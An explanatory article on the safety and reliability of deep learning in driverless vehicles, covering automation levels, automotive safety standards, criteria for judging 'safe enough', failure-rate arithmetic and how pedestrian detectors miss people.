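# Safety and reliability of deep learning in autonomous driving: from perception errors to fully automated systems

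## What a driverless system does and what has to be shown

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do all the driving and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. The best-known examples are robotaxis, such as those the company Waymo runs in several American cities. These vehicles depend on deep learning, a family of methods for fitting a neural network (a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers) to a large collection of examples. Neural networks find the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights in the sensor data, and in newer designs they also choose much of the path. They do this far better than hand-written programs did, but they make mistakes that nobody can list in advance. The developer therefore has to show that the vehicle is safe enough to run without a driver, and people outside the company need a way to check this.

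### Levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the human and the machine divide the driving. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the feature. From Level 3 upward the machine performs the whole driving task while it is on, and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS may hand the task back to a person. A Level 4 ADS never depends on a person taking over, but it works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which its developer designed it, such as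 certain streets, speeds, weather and light. Level 5 has no such limits. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule of thumb that "if you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

The level describes the division of roles the manufacturer has chosen, not how well the system performs. SAE International notes that shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their ODD is so simple. On a robotaxi in mixed traffic, the same label means that the design does not rely on a human backup, but it does not show that the vehicle can operate without one.

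Higher levels of automation remove the human safeguard in stages. At Level 2 the driver watches the road, so when the software misses a pedestrian the driver may still brake. At Level 3 the user need not watch. The ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready, which helps when a radar fails or the motorway ends. It doesn't help when the system misses a pedestrian, because an undetected error triggers no request. At Level 4 the ADS cannot rely on the user to take over. When a part breaks or the weather moves outside the ODD, the ADS itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. In one of SAE International's examples, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. The person inside counts as a passenger and may be asleep. A remote assistant may look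 through the cameras and confirm that an object in the lane is an empty bag, but remote assistance by definition excludes real-time driving, so the assistant does not brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

### One driving cycle

A Level 4 robotaxi might be travelling at 40 km/h along a city street inside its ODD when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van into its path. If this happened once per 1,000 miles, an assumed figure chosen for simple arithmetic, it would happen a thousand times in a million miles, and a response that works 99 times in 100 would fail ten times. At 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11.1 metres each second, so it travels about 1.1 metres further for every tenth of a second of delay.

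The system repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. While the van blocks the view, these sensors pick up little or nothing of the pedestrian. Perception turns the sensor data into a description of what is on the road and where, which here is first a stationary van and then a person beside its front corner. Prediction estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds, since the pedestrian may walk on, freeze or jump back. Planning selects a path and a speed, and control converts them into brake pressure and steering angle. The planner cannot brake for a person whom perception has not detected, but it can slow the vehicle beside a parked van before anyone appears, which makes a late detection less dangerous.

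These names describe tasks the system must do, but the software need not have five matching parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects and other features, and a slower vision-language model for rare scenes that need interpretation. Waymo (2026) repeats the division and assigns real-time control to the fast component, which would therefore have to detect the pedestrian by the van. Tsui's diagram in *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both components feeding another network, whose outputs include driving actions and forecasts of what other road users will do. End-to-end models, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a path, make the stages even harder to separate.

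### How a detector learns

The part of perception that finds pedestrians is a detection network: sensor data goes in, and boxes with labels come out. Engineers build it by supervised learning. They collect recordings, and annotators draw a box around every pedestrian, car and cyclist. This gives pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), where X is the sensor data and Y the correct answer. Write f for the network. A loss function L(f(X), Y) measures how far the network's answer lies from the correct one, and training adjusts the numbers inside f, step by step, to lower the average loss over the examples:

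(1/n) · Σ L(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

This average is the "empirical risk" in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a study of how learned software might pass safety certification. The average that matters on the road is the loss over everything the vehicle will ever encounter. Engineers can't compute that, so they estimate it from examples they kept out of training.

The network learns to detect pedestrians from labelled examples, not from a rule for what a pedestrian is. Training produces a function that responds more or less strongly to patterns that went with the label, and it gives each candidate box a score, usually between 0 and 1. The first frames of the van scene may show only a shoulder and a shoe. Similar patches in the training data sometimes belonged to people and sometimes to mirrors, bins or shadows, so an intermediate score gives the lowest average loss for them. Engineers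 then set a threshold above which the system treats the box as a pedestrian. If the threshold is high, the system may detect the pedestrian late or not at all; the second error is called a missed detection or false negative. A low threshold makes the vehicle brake for shadows, which is dangerous when another car follows closely. A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that the network is right nine times in ten.

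In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the car industry's main safety standard, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) concluded that engineers must assume a learned component will fail periodically. The component's measured error rate is only a statistical estimate, and it can be biased because the situations that matter most for safety are often rare and so have few examples in the data.

### Reliability, safety and assurance

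If the developer nevertheless has a good estimate of the error rate, that estimate is evidence of reliability. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* uses a definition from aviation, in which reliability is the probability that a component does its required job for a set length of time without failing, under specified conditions. Reliability therefore depends on what is required and which conditions are specified. Suppose a detector is required to report a pedestrian once half the body is in view, and it always does. The detector is perfectly reliable, but the vehicle will still hit the person if that leaves too little road to stop from 40 km/h.

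Safety concerns harm, and the standards define it as the absence of unreasonable risk. A system can therefore be safe even if it is fairly unreliable. For example, a robotaxi that often fails to leave the kerb is inconvenient but mostly harmless.

Assurance is justified confidence that the system is safe. A vehicle might be safe without anyone having good grounds to believe it, but a decision to launch requires those grounds. After 5,000 miles without incident, a robotaxi will have encountered the van scene about five times. A system that fails in one encounter out of a hundred would still get through all five about 95 percent of the time, so the clean record is weak evidence of safety. Developers present stronger grounds in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence.

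### When nobody can write the specification

For most car electronics, engineers earn this confidence through an established process. They write down what a component must do, refine that into a design, write the code, and test each stage against the matching requirement. The process is called the V-model because diagrams of it show refinement going down the left side of a V and testing coming up the right. It is the reference process in the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018). The V-model suits a brake controller well because an engineer can state the required pressure for each pedal position, and a reviewer can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it is there to prevent.

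The route needs a complete specification at the top, but Salay and colleagues ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" "An upright human figure" excludes a wheelchair user and a child crouching for a ball, and it includes a figure on a poster. Adding clauses to the definition brings more exceptions. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest, which suggests that learning from examples may be the only way to build this function. They also reject using the training set as the specification. The set is necessarily incomplete and may not be representative, and a network that reproduces it only matches the data it was trained on.

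They conclude that engineers can still state a high-level requirement and trace it to a hazard, and can specify what the training data must contain and check that it does. Partial rules also help. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet, software can discard any detection that is. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a testable requirement that every bounding box be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. But a detector that drew no box around the person by the van would satisfy this requirement. The guidance calls the difference between what people implicitly intend and what the explicit requirements state a "semantic gap", and *Safe AI* (2022) traces weak acceptance criteria to the same gap. Practitioners work around this gap. One engineer in the interview study *Requirements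 Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) described high-level metrics for safety, performance and comfort that were "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

Verification, the right-hand side of the V, is also harder. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that if perception cannot be fully specified, it cannot be fully verified, so testing stays incomplete however long it goes on. Many of the usual checks on code also apply less well to a neural network, or not at all. Salay and colleagues reviewed the software techniques in ISO 26262 and found that black-box methods such as testing boundary values carry over, code walk-throughs need adapting, and a rule against reusing variable names has no meaning for a network.

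Much of the remaining evidence is statistical and may be too weak to show that the system is safe. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* considers a model whose uncertainty is well above the system's acceptable risk. In that case, stricter software engineering doesn't help, and something outside the model has to filter out its errors. Salay and colleagues expect the same for the most demanding functions, where they doubt that better training data alone could ever lower the error rate enough.

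### Three sources of danger and three standards

In the van scene, a loose camera connector or a programming mistake that leaves an old image in memory can mean that the brakes never receive a command. ISO 26262 covers such faults as a matter of functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It deals with random hardware failures and with systematic ones, which come from mistakes in design or production. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how far people could still control the outcome. The ratings yield an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D demanding the most rigour, or the grade QM (quality management) where the standard requires no special safety measures. Removing the driver matters because the result depends partly on whether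 people can control the outcome. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which a common situation with possibly fatal harm gets ASIL B if the event is simply controllable and ASIL D if it is difficult or impossible to control.

The car can also hit the pedestrian when no part is faulty. If the sun is low and the pedestrian's coat is dark, the system may miss the pedestrian even though the cameras and network perform as built. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases, and engineers abbreviate its subject to SOTIF. The low sun is a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that exposes a weakness in the system. The weakness may be in performance, as here, or in specification, for instance if nobody required the planner to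 slow down beside parked vans. ISO 26262 does not cover these cases because it assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show how a developer who relies on fault analysis alone can underestimate a hazard. They analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. In the fault analysis, they graded unintended activation only QM because the driver remains responsible. But if a perception network wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go where steering is still necessary, and in the SOTIF analysis they rated that hazard as capable of causing severe injury. The case is hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to any component whose grade depends on a human correcting its errors.

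Finally, the weakness may lie in how the network learned. If annotators drew a box only once a pedestrian was wholly in view, for example, the network would learn to give half-hidden people low scores. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, addresses weaknesses of this kind, from the requirements and data through to checks in operation. Its boundary with SOTIF is blurred, since ISO 21448 also includes insufficiencies of AI algorithms in its scope. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements without replacing either. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) give a workable rule in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, and the conventional components around it stay under ISO 26262. A function that depends on complex sensors such as cameras or lidar also needs ISO 21448, so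 a robotaxi needs all three standards.

Sorting the causes is useful because they have different remedies. A second camera compensates for a loose connector on the first. It may do little against low sun if both cameras face the same way, and nothing about bad labels if both feed networks trained on those labels.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves an important piece of work to others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that it presupposes a vehicle-level risk criterion that someone has already broken down into error rates for the AI component, and that for Level 3 systems no such breakdown exists. Level 4 can hardly be easier, with no person to fall back on. ISO has since published ISO/TS 5083, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) cites alongside the other three and which covers the design, verification and validation of the whole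 ADS. Even so, each developer has to settle on a tolerable risk before a figure for missed pedestrians can mean anything. The work therefore runs roughly in this order, with returns to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up a problem:

1. Set the acceptance criterion, the test that the remaining risk must pass before launch.
2. Find out how learned perception fails, and under which triggering conditions.
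3. Derive requirements for the perception model and its data, then train and test the model against them.
4. Design the vehicle and its computer so that a single error does not cause a crash.
5. Test the complete system in simulation and on the road.
6. Put the claims and the evidence into a safety case and submit it to review.
7. Monitor the fleet after launch, and revise the case when its claims stop being true.

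## Deciding how safe is safe enough

A developer first chooses an acceptance criterion. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the definitions that Waymo takes from the standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk left after the safety measures. A validation target is the value a developer uses to argue that the system meets the criterion. In the van scene, the criterion might be that robotaxis injure no more pedestrians than human drivers do, and the validation target might be a maximum number of failures in 100,000 encounters.

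Four criteria come up most often in the standards, laws and research, sometimes in combination.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

The standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and this definition can serve as the criterion for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition allows for some risk, since no driving is free of it. It also covers hazards of every kind, so a reviewer can object to a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine even if nobody was harmed.

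Its weakness is that it does not set a level of acceptable risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a formal vocabulary of risk for automated driving, treats "acceptable", "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms, so replacing one word with another does not help to set a number. Someone, often the developer, has to supply the number or a comparison. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises an industry white paper because its definitions mention legal and social criteria but seem to give developers "an outsized vote".

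Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to how regulators apply the criterion. They rely mostly on recalls, which require a specific defect to repair, such as weak brakes. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old, reacting quickly but missing subtle signs of danger. The roads could become more dangerous than they are today, yet there might be no specific defect to justify a recall. This is a problem with recall practice more than with the definition, since a developer or regulator can include a crash-rate test, as Waymo does.

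### A competent and careful human driver

Another option is to compare the vehicle with a good human driver. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), their benchmark is to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The UK government proposes the same standard in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

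This driver is better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some people who responded to the UK government still thought the standard was too low for a machine that never tires. The government replied that nobody has defined or measured a higher standard, and that requiring a stricter one would delay vehicles that could save lives. In an earlier government's consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it.

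Nobody can put this driver on a test track. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises UN guidance that lets manufacturers use a model of a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, without presuming that any approach is better. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the driver as someone skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The UK draft lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It sets no numerical target, partly because small early fleets would produce too little data and because collision statistics arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

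An examiner can check behaviour before launch, such as whether the car slows beside a van. The UK government also expects vehicles that behave carefully to make the roads safer overall, but careful behaviour in a learned system does not guarantee this. A robotaxi could slow beside every van in the test and still miss one pedestrian in 10,000, for reasons that would not cause a human driver to miss them. Safety assessments therefore need statistical evidence as well as behavioural tests.

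### Fewer harms than human driving

Positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would in comparable driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German ethics commission, which held in 2017 that licensing is unjustified unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The idea is appealing because people die on the roads every day, and a fleet that passes this test reduces the number.

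People disagree about how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying them when they are 10 percent safer. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers might be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

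A fair comparison is also hard to construct. One of Koopman and Widen's examples compares a new car on empty city streets in fair weather with an average human driver in a 12-year-old car, who sometimes drives through snow on dangerous secondary roads. Road type alone changes the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania by a factor of about five, enough to cancel an apparent fourfold improvement. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends comparing against rates for the vehicle's own ODD rather than a national average. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the EU's rules include this link to the ODD, but an earlier UN regulation does not.

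An automated driver that is worse than a human can also look safer because its car is better equipped. Suppose automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths per mile than the existing fleet, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The same cars might be safer still with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

### Risk as low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") criterion requires the developer to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) finds references to ALARP in UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, and in the British specification PAS 1881, but notes that positive risk balance now attracts more attention.

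ALARP has the advantage that a developer cannot stop at human-level safety while cheap improvements remain. But somebody has to judge which costs are reasonable, and the developer usually knows the most about them. ALARP also needs a separate upper limit on risk, because a vehicle could be as safe as today's technology reasonably allows and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### One vehicle, different verdicts

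Suppose the robotaxi passes the parked van at 40 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. If the vehicle starts braking after half a second and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. An attentive human driver with the same speed and brakes but a reaction time of one second would hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. A careful driver who had already slowed to 25 km/h because of the van would stop after 10.4 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

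If the whole fleet also injures 20 percent fewer people per mile than human drivers do in comparable conditions, it passes on positive risk balance. It fails the competent and careful driver standard, because such a driver would have slowed down. It also fails on ALARP if slowing beside vans adds only a few seconds to a trip. Under absence of unreasonable risk, the result depends on whether the reviewer treats the speed past the van as a defect in itself. Koopman's city of 18-year-olds has no defect to recall, but it fails on positive risk balance if its roads become more dangerous.

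Opinion has already divided in this way over a real crash, in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasted two benchmarks for the vehicle. Comparing it with a driver who is always attentive focuses mainly on its reaction time, while comparing it with a careful and competent driver focuses on whether it was already driving cautiously enough for a school drop-off with double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and children in view. Koopman takes the second view in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, arguing that the presence of schoolchildren alone called for extra caution.

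### Waymo's twelve criteria for a launch review

A developer can use several of these tests at once. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo divides its overall goal into twelve criteria and reviews each new release against them.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak performance, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse |
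| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | The requirements that have not passed their checks, and the risk they leave |
| Collision avoidance testing | Outcomes in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with a human benchmark |
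| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders |
| High severity | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, and the rate at which new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, graded by the worst plausible harm |
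| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New hazards from vehicles already in service |

Some of these criteria measure how the vehicle drives, while others measure whether engineers have completed their work properly. The criterion for predicted collision risk is similar to positive risk balance. Collision avoidance testing can use Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. If the modelled driver enters the van scene at the robotaxi's speed, the robotaxi does well, because it hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h and the modelled driver hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h. The review of vulnerable road users gives Waymo another chance to notice that the vehicle approached too fast.

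Waymo sets its targets before each review, but the paper does not include them, so outsiders can see the criteria but not the results needed to meet them. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Reviewers weigh the twelve results together rather than combining them with a formula. No criterion automatically outranks the rest, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

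### When a better average hides a worse risk

Positive risk balance adds up harm across everybody, so a gain for some people can offset a loss for others. In a deliberately extreme example from Koopman, all American cars become autonomous and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Few people would call those cars acceptably safe, despite the lower death toll.

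The case combines two objections, one about who bears the risk and one about negligent driving, meaning driving with less care than an ordinarily prudent person would take. For the first, Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. For the second, Koopman and Widen imagine that pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but that every remaining death involves an automated vehicle rolling through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, so the risk hasn't shifted onto them, but each death still results from conduct that would be inexcusable in a person.

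Part of the argument is Koopman's forecast, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, that people will ask after each dramatic crash whether a human driver would have done better. Even if that is right, public anger would not show that the 30,000 people saved count for less. The stronger argument is that the child in the crosswalk was entitled to ordinary care, and that saving lives elsewhere does not cancel that entitlement.

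The main reply, from Kalra and Groves, is that more people will die if society waits for a near-perfect vehicle, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Koopman and Widen answer that a new fleet has not driven far enough to show that it reduces deaths. Another reply is that the feared shift in risk may not happen. Waymo's own figures, which the UK government quotes in *Automated vehicles*, show a larger fall in pedestrian injury crashes than in serious-injury crashes overall.

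Regulators can also keep a requirement for average safety and add a limit on the risk to each group. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report under which no category of road user should face more harm than before. The UK draft is weaker, ruling out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". The stricter limit is hard to apply because, if analysts divide road users into enough groups, some group will look worse off by chance, and small groups provide little data for checking whether the increase in harm is real.

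Favarò and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose between averages and single events, and they use both. Koopman also wants both, so the remaining disagreement is about vehicles that do well on one and badly on the other. Koopman treats each requirement as a constraint, so a vehicle that fails one is unacceptable however good its other results are. Under Waymo's process, reviewers could in principle let a low predicted collision rate outweigh a weak result near parked vans. Koopman's rule protects pedestrians more firmly, but one narrow failure could keep a fleet off the road even if it would save lives overall. Waymo's process avoids that problem but depends on judgements that outsiders cannot check.

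### From a death rate to a failure rate

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to its 10 November press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the rate for the whole of 2025 at 1.10. Its state estimates for the first quarter of 2026 ranged from 0.38 in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi, so a single national figure is only a rough guide. Koopman (2024) attributes 28 percent of deaths to driving under the influence. Removing those deaths while leaving the miles unchanged would lower the 1.02 rate to about 0.73.

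Suppose the developer allows the van hazard to cause at most one collision per 100 million miles. At one encounter per 1,000 miles, that distance contains 100,000 encounters. The permitted failure rate is the permitted collision rate divided by the encounter rate:

(1 / 100,000,000) ÷ (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 100,000

At most one in 100,000 encounters may therefore end in a collision. A system that avoids a collision in 99 of every 100 encounters would collide a thousand times as often as this target allows. Both inputs to this calculation are assumed.

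In a real project each input would be uncertain. The encounter rate depends on the street and the time of day. If pedestrians stepped out once per 100 miles, the target would tighten to one failure in a million encounters. The death rate also depends on how severe the collisions are. If every collision were fatal, this one hazard would cause 1 death per 100 million miles, nearly the national rate for all causes combined. If one in ten were fatal, it would cause 0.1 deaths over the same distance, and the developer would still have to allow for deaths from red lights, cyclists, junctions and every other hazard. There is no standard method for dividing the total among them.

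The target also applies to the whole vehicle, not just the detector. At 40 km/h the robotaxi hits a pedestrian who appears 12 metres ahead even when perception works as designed. If that happens more than once in 100,000 encounters, approaching more slowly would meet the target, but a better network would not unless it also shortened the half-second delay. The calculation also treats failures as independent. Koopman and Widen point out that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

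## Finding how learned perception fails

Engineers need a list of the ways the vehicle can fail, because a target of one collision in 100,000 encounters does not identify what might cause that collision. Much of the list concerns perception. They start it by reasoning backwards from dangerous behaviour, then add to it from measured detector errors and real crashes.

### Tracing a hazard back to the scene

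The analysis starts with what the vehicle does, because a perception error causes harm only if the vehicle acts on it. A robotaxi that labels a parked van as a lorry will usually drive past it in the same way. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a common method, analysts look for commands that would be dangerous if wrong, late or missing. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes research that used STPA to find hazardous control actions in a lane-keeping feature, then examined the weaknesses behind them under various triggering conditions.

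In the van scene, the hazard is that the car brakes too late or not at all. The analyst next lists the perception errors that could lead to this. The detector may draw no box around the pedestrian, or the box may have the wrong label, be a metre too close to the kerb or arrive late. Each error has its own possible triggering conditions. Low sun, a dark coat or rain on the lens could explain a missing box, and the network could misplace a box by merging the pedestrian's outline with the van's. Engineers can then test these conditions one at a time and in combination, since a detector may work in low sun and on dark coats but fail when the two occur together.

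Analysts can also work forwards from the known weaknesses of neural networks, as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) does. In one entry in its hazard table, poor generalisation leads to an undetected object and then a fatal collision. In another, slow processing makes the vehicle brake or steer too late, and the hazard gets the worst rating for controllability because no driver could take over in time. Slow processing is easy to overlook when listing street scenes. The two approaches therefore complement each other, although neither will reveal a triggering condition that nobody has imagined.

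### How a wrong output reaches the brakes

Perception errors fall into a few classes, which affect the brakes and steering in different ways.

| Error | Example in the van scene | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No box around the pedestrian | The planner has nothing to brake for and keeps its speed |
| Wrong class | The pedestrian gets the label "pole" | The planner expects the object to stay still and drives past it |
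| Wrong position or speed | The box sits a metre too close to the kerb | The path looks clear, so the vehicle brakes late or steers too close |
| Unstable track | The box disappears and returns as a new object | The system loses its estimate of the pedestrian's movement and reacts late |
| False alarm | The van's shadow gets the label "pedestrian" | The vehicle brakes hard or swerves for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |
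| Wrong prediction | The system expects the pedestrian to wait beside the van | The vehicle brakes only after the pedestrian keeps walking |

A track is the system's record of one object over time. The software matches boxes from successive images and uses the changes between them to estimate the object's speed and direction. Designers may require several matching boxes before they trust a track, because a false box often disappears after one image. If this check added 0.2 seconds to the robotaxi's half-second delay, the robotaxi would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h instead of 21 km/h, even though the detector found the pedestrian in the first image.

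The score threshold creates a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6 percent of the pedestrians at a threshold of 0.25 and 10.8 percent at 0.75. Over the same range, the miss rate of another detector, ALFNet, rose from 34 to 61 percent.

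### Why trained networks make these errors

One cause of failure is that training minimises average error, so common objects influence the network far more than rare ones. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera-based detectors on images that contained 139,549 cars but only 2,732 buses. In bad weather and at night, detection worsened most for buses and stayed comparatively stable for cars. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the fog images contained only 23 buses and the night images only 57.

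The same experiment measured distribution shift, the difference between the training data and what a model meets in use. All 12,424 training images showed clear daytime scenes. Mahin and colleagues then tested the detectors, with no further training, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. They scored them by mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises it for false boxes, and calculated the relative loss:

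drop = (clear-weather score − bad-weather score) / clear-weather score

The largest drop was 62.9 percent, at night, which would lower a detector's score from 0.50 in clear weather to 0.19. The detector DETR was the least robust overall, keeping about 69 percent of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

These numbers don't measure how well a robotaxi sees at night. The clear images came from one dataset and the others from a second, so the drop includes any differences in cameras, streets and labelling. A robotaxi developer would also train on night images and might add lidar and radar. The experiment does show that a good daytime score is no evidence of good performance at night. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that research on bad weather usually reports average precision, which combines results over many thresholds, while a vehicle operates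 at a particular one. It also points out that test sets of real bad weather are small. One widely used set of foggy scenes has only 101 images, too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 100,000.

Networks can also rely on misleading cues. If most pedestrians in the training data are on crossings, the painted stripes may raise the network's score for a pedestrian, and the person beside the van will score lower because there are no stripes. Ordinary testing can easily miss this, because test images from the same source contain the same stripes. Mahin and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that image networks rely heavily on texture and generalise better after training that favours shape.

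Overconfident scores make errors harder to catch. If the network gives a false box a score of 0.95, the planner has little basis for rejecting it. To measure how well scores match accuracy, researchers sort boxes into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. If 1,000 boxes have an average score of 0.9 but only 700 are correct, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap across groups, weighted by the number of boxes in each. In the weather experiment, the YOLO detectors had the smallest calibration errors. But this measure covers only the boxes a detector produces, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss pedestrians.

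Label errors, such as missing boxes around half-hidden people, distort testing as well as training. If the test set also lacks those boxes, a detector is not penalized for missing such a person, and finding one counts as a false alarm. The reported accuracy can then look excellent even though the vehicle remains weak at detecting half-hidden people, such as someone beside a van.

Finally, someone may design a pattern to mislead the network. These adversarial patterns exploit the features a network responds to and may look harmless to a person. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* warns that they can mislead a system without triggering its usual safety responses.

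An error in a single image may not cause a crash, however. The pattern has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change, and lidar and radar data may contradict the camera. If the pattern hides a pedestrian for only a tenth of a second, the robotaxi travels another 1.1 metres before it reacts. Brief errors would be more dangerous if each one made the system discard its track of the pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to test an attack's effect on the complete vehicle, because its success rate on single images cannot show how dangerous it is.

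### Which pedestrians detectors miss

An average miss rate can hide large differences between pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors were more likely to miss pedestrians who were seen from the side, had their legs together or held their arms straight. The side view matters especially because a vehicle typically sees people from the side when they cross its path, as with the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van.

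Hidden legs and feet also caused more misses than a hidden head or upper body. At a threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher for pedestrians with a hidden ankle than for those with a visible one. The difference was about 5 points for a hidden eye. Cascade R-CNN was less sensitive, with a difference of about 9 points for an ankle. The ankle itself may not be the reason, since objects that hide it often hide the knee and hip too. Either way, a bonnet or a low wall can make a person much harder for the robotaxi to detect, even when their face is visible.

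Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults and had a miss rate 1.19 percent higher for women than for men. Another study they cite found 2.8 percent lower precision for people with darker skin in low light.

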